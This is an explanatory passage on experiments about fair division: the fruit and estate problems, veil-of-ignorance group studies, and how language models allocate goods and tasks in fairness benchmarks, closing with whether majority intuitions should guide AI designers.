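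Yaari and Bar-Hillel also compared two problems that both concern needs. In the new problem, Jones needs a vitamin found only in grapefruit, but can absorb it only with a second vitamin, found only in avocados. Smith needs only the second vitamin. The possible pairs of benefits are the same as in the original problem, yet only 37% of 110 respondents gave both people 800 milligrams, and 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. The second division gives Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith cannot use, and splits the avocados equally. Some respondents may therefore have been dividing the contested fruit rather than the benefits. Here too a welfarist can question the units, since a milligram of one vitamin may not be worth a milligram of the other.

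The versions about needs also test scale invariance. Lowering Smith's figure from 50 to 20 multiplies all of Smith's utilities by 0.4. Maximizing the product still gives Jones all 12 grapefruit, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still gives Jones eight. But most respondents compensated Smith by giving Jones only four. Most respondents therefore rejected scale invariance when the figures measured need, but they were much less willing to compensate Smith for a weaker taste for fruit.

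People were more divided in a version where nobody knows how much of the vitamin the fruits contain, and Jones and Smith only believe the original figures. Of 145 respondents, 51% chose the division under which each man believes he gets 800 milligrams, and 34% split both fruits equally. The equal split ignores these beliefs, but both men would prefer a division that gives Jones nine grapefruit and Smith everything else.

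To avoid this conflict with Pareto efficiency, Yaari and Bar-Hillel described an estate worth $1,000 that one heir believes is worth $1,200 and the other believes is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52% gave each heir $500. The other 48% gave $600 to the heir with the higher estimate and $400 to the other, so that each would think he had received half.

No simple rule fits all these answers. *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, which uses similar problems, starts from the idea that people's shares should be proportional to how they compare on some relevant dimension. It concludes that it is very hard to be more specific without being ad hoc.

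### Groups that chose a guaranteed minimum

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, wanted judgements that self-interest had not distorted, so they built a laboratory version of the veil of ignorance. Groups of five students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw discussed four principles for distributing income:

- Maximise the lowest income, as in Rawls's difference principle.
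- Maximise the average income.
- Maximise the average, subject to a guaranteed minimum.
- Maximise the average, subject to a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

The group's choice determined real payments. In most of the experiments, a random draw then assigned each member an income, so nobody knew in advance who would do well.

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about 78% chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten groups chose to maximise average income without a minimum, and one chose to maximise the lowest income. Participants wanted to protect people from destitution without removing the incentive to work. One hoped to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry."

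The favoured principle, which is not one of the six main welfare functions, requires choosing a guaranteed minimum, just as the power means require choosing a number. In the running example, where policies A, B and C give two users (10, 1), (6, 4) and (4.5, 4.5), the principle selects A if the minimum is at most 1, B if it is above 1 and at most 4, and C if it is above 4 and at most 4.5. The groups agreed less about the minimum than about the principle. The average minimum was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American universities, but about $19,700 in Warsaw.

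The result is stronger evidence against maximin than against Harsanyi, who favoured maximising average utility, not average income. Since money usually has diminishing returns, a distribution with a decent minimum income can have the highest average utility even if its average income is lower. The groups also chose from only four options, which did not include the product or generalised Gini welfare.

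Caution about risk does not seem to explain why people want a minimum. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), an early report on these experiments, found little connection between people's attitudes to risk and the principles they supported. The one correlation was weak and unexpected, as people more willing to take risks were slightly more favourable to Rawls's principle.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

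Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, applied the same device to AI. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies, in which each participant harvested trees from a field as part of a group of four. Some fields had more trees than others, and an AI assistant could help some of the group. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged members or maximize the harvest by helping those with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

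In the first four studies, not knowing their own position multiplied participants' odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged by 9.3, 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the verbal descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" beside charts of the results, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect may therefore depend on words that bring disadvantage to mind.

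The researchers then gave participants a new position and asked them to choose again. In the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil did so again, even though their new position gave them a selfish reason to switch, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. Among people who had first chosen to maximise the harvest, 29% of those behind the veil and 33% of the others repeated that choice when it was against their interests.

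Participants' explanations suggest that fairness mattered more than risk. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. However, participants gave these explanations after choosing and seeing the result, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons. In the fourth study, the veil made participants more likely to help the disadvantaged even though they knew the rest of their group were bots, so concern for other people can hardly be the whole explanation there.

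These results do not contradict those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer, because Weidinger and colleagues did not offer a principle that combines a high total with a guaranteed minimum. They recommend testing one in future studies.

### What language models choose

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 ten problems that people had answered in an earlier questionnaire. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered every problem 100 times. One problem has three goods and five units of money to divide among three people.

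| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's value | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person's value | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person's value | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good with their own number, the second person has a utility of 40 and the others have 45. Giving the money to the second person makes everyone's utility 45, but the third person then envies the first, whose good they value at 50. Giving the money to the third person removes the envy and leaves utilities of 45, 40 and 50. Among the human respondents, 55.1% chose equal utilities and 12.7% chose the division without envy. GPT-4o chose equal utilities in 8% of its answers and Gemini did in 2%, while the other two models never did.

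The pattern was similar in a problem without money. About a third of the people chose the only perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did.

Two of the four models chose equal divisions more often when they could pick from a list. When Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still picked it in less than 2% of their answers. The models' explanations show that they often built divisions by giving goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, a method that rarely finds an equal division. GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have produced few equal divisions on their own because they couldn't find them, not because they favored other divisions.

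*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model assigned a series of tasks to 12 smaller language models representing members of a community. The benchmark treats receiving a task as a benefit, like getting a job. It measures efficiency as successful tasks per unit of cost, and fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each member received. The overall score is the product of the two.

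In this test from October 2025, the models' fairness ranged from 0.415 to 0.637, compared with 0.817 for assigning tasks at random. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are utilitarian by default. But their efficiency measure is not the sum of the recipients' welfare. If each task would benefit any recipient equally, the recipients' welfare gives a utilitarian no reason to favour the most productive ones.

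The models also scored low on efficiency, from about 35 to 69, while a simple rule that favoured the members with the best record reached 122. Random assignment had a higher overall score than 15 of the 20 models. One reason is that some models relied more on the initial public ratings than on how well members performed, so their choices reflect poor judgement as well as values.

The models' choices also changed with the instructions. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one-sentence answers, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Across ten models, promising rewards for equal distributions or threatening penalties for unequal ones raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to fairness as a norm or an intrinsic value had smaller effects.

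Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of language-model agents. The average with a guaranteed minimum was chosen by 29 of the 33 agent groups, compared with 23 of the 34 human groups used as a baseline. Three agent groups failed to agree, compared with seven human groups. Those seven are probably the Warsaw groups that, according to Frohlich and Oppenheimer, had to vote after five minutes and got no second chance. If so, the difference is weak evidence that people are less able to agree than language models.

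The agents' agreement was also fragile. The table shows how it changed when Deck and colleagues varied the models' origin or the language of the agents' descriptions.

| Agents | Groups | Average with a minimum | Highest minimum | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US models | 33 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| Chinese models | 33 | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| English | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin | 34 | 27 | 1 | 6 |
| Spanish | 34 | 17 | 0 | 15 |

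If a designer let such agents choose the objective, the model and language used would partly determine which objective they chose. The agents may also have learned about Rawls or the original experiment from their training data, so their agreement with people is not independent support for the principle.

### From cases to axioms

A person's judgement about one case rarely shows which rule they are following. In the original fruit problem, maximin and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution recommend the same division, so the 82% who chose it could have been following either. The two rules recommend different divisions when Smith's figure is 20, and the responses to that version favour maximin.

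But people who apply a rule to one case may reject what it implies in others. When Smith gets only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, maximin leaves Jones with two grapefruit, and 62% of respondents chose a different division. Similarly, a group may want a guaranteed minimum of $10,000 without accepting that leaving one person a dollar short is worse than any loss in average income. Learning a welfare function from people's past decisions has the same limitation, since the function may have consequences they never considered.

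### Whether majority intuition should bind a designer

Frohlich and Oppenheimer defend experiments by arguing that philosophers reasoning alone have failed to agree. They think one person cannot understand other people's values and experiences well enough to balance everyone's interests, but a diverse group deliberating impartially may do better. Weidinger and colleagues add that developers should not impose their own moral beliefs on systems that affect a whole society. They give more authority to principles that people still endorse even when those principles leave them worse off.

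Deck and colleagues warn against treating agreement with people as proof that a system is ethical, because what people believe does not establish what is right. A majority can be prejudiced or overlook a minority's interests. Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that near-consensus is not enough, and claim authority for their groups' choices only to the extent that the experiment made participants impartial. They found that Polish and North American students differed greatly in background and attitudes but chose similar principles, which is some evidence of impartiality. Students and British internet users are still a narrow sample of the people whom an AI system might affect.

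Yaari and Bar-Hillel take a position between these views. They use Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles to fit their judgements about cases, and sometimes revise the judgements to fit the principles. On this view a designer may overrule popular opinion, but should explain why when almost everyone rejects a rule's result. For example, 98% rejected giving Jones all the grapefruit, the division that maximises both the sum and the product. Opinion on the estate split 52 to 48, and a majority that small is no reason to prefer either answer.
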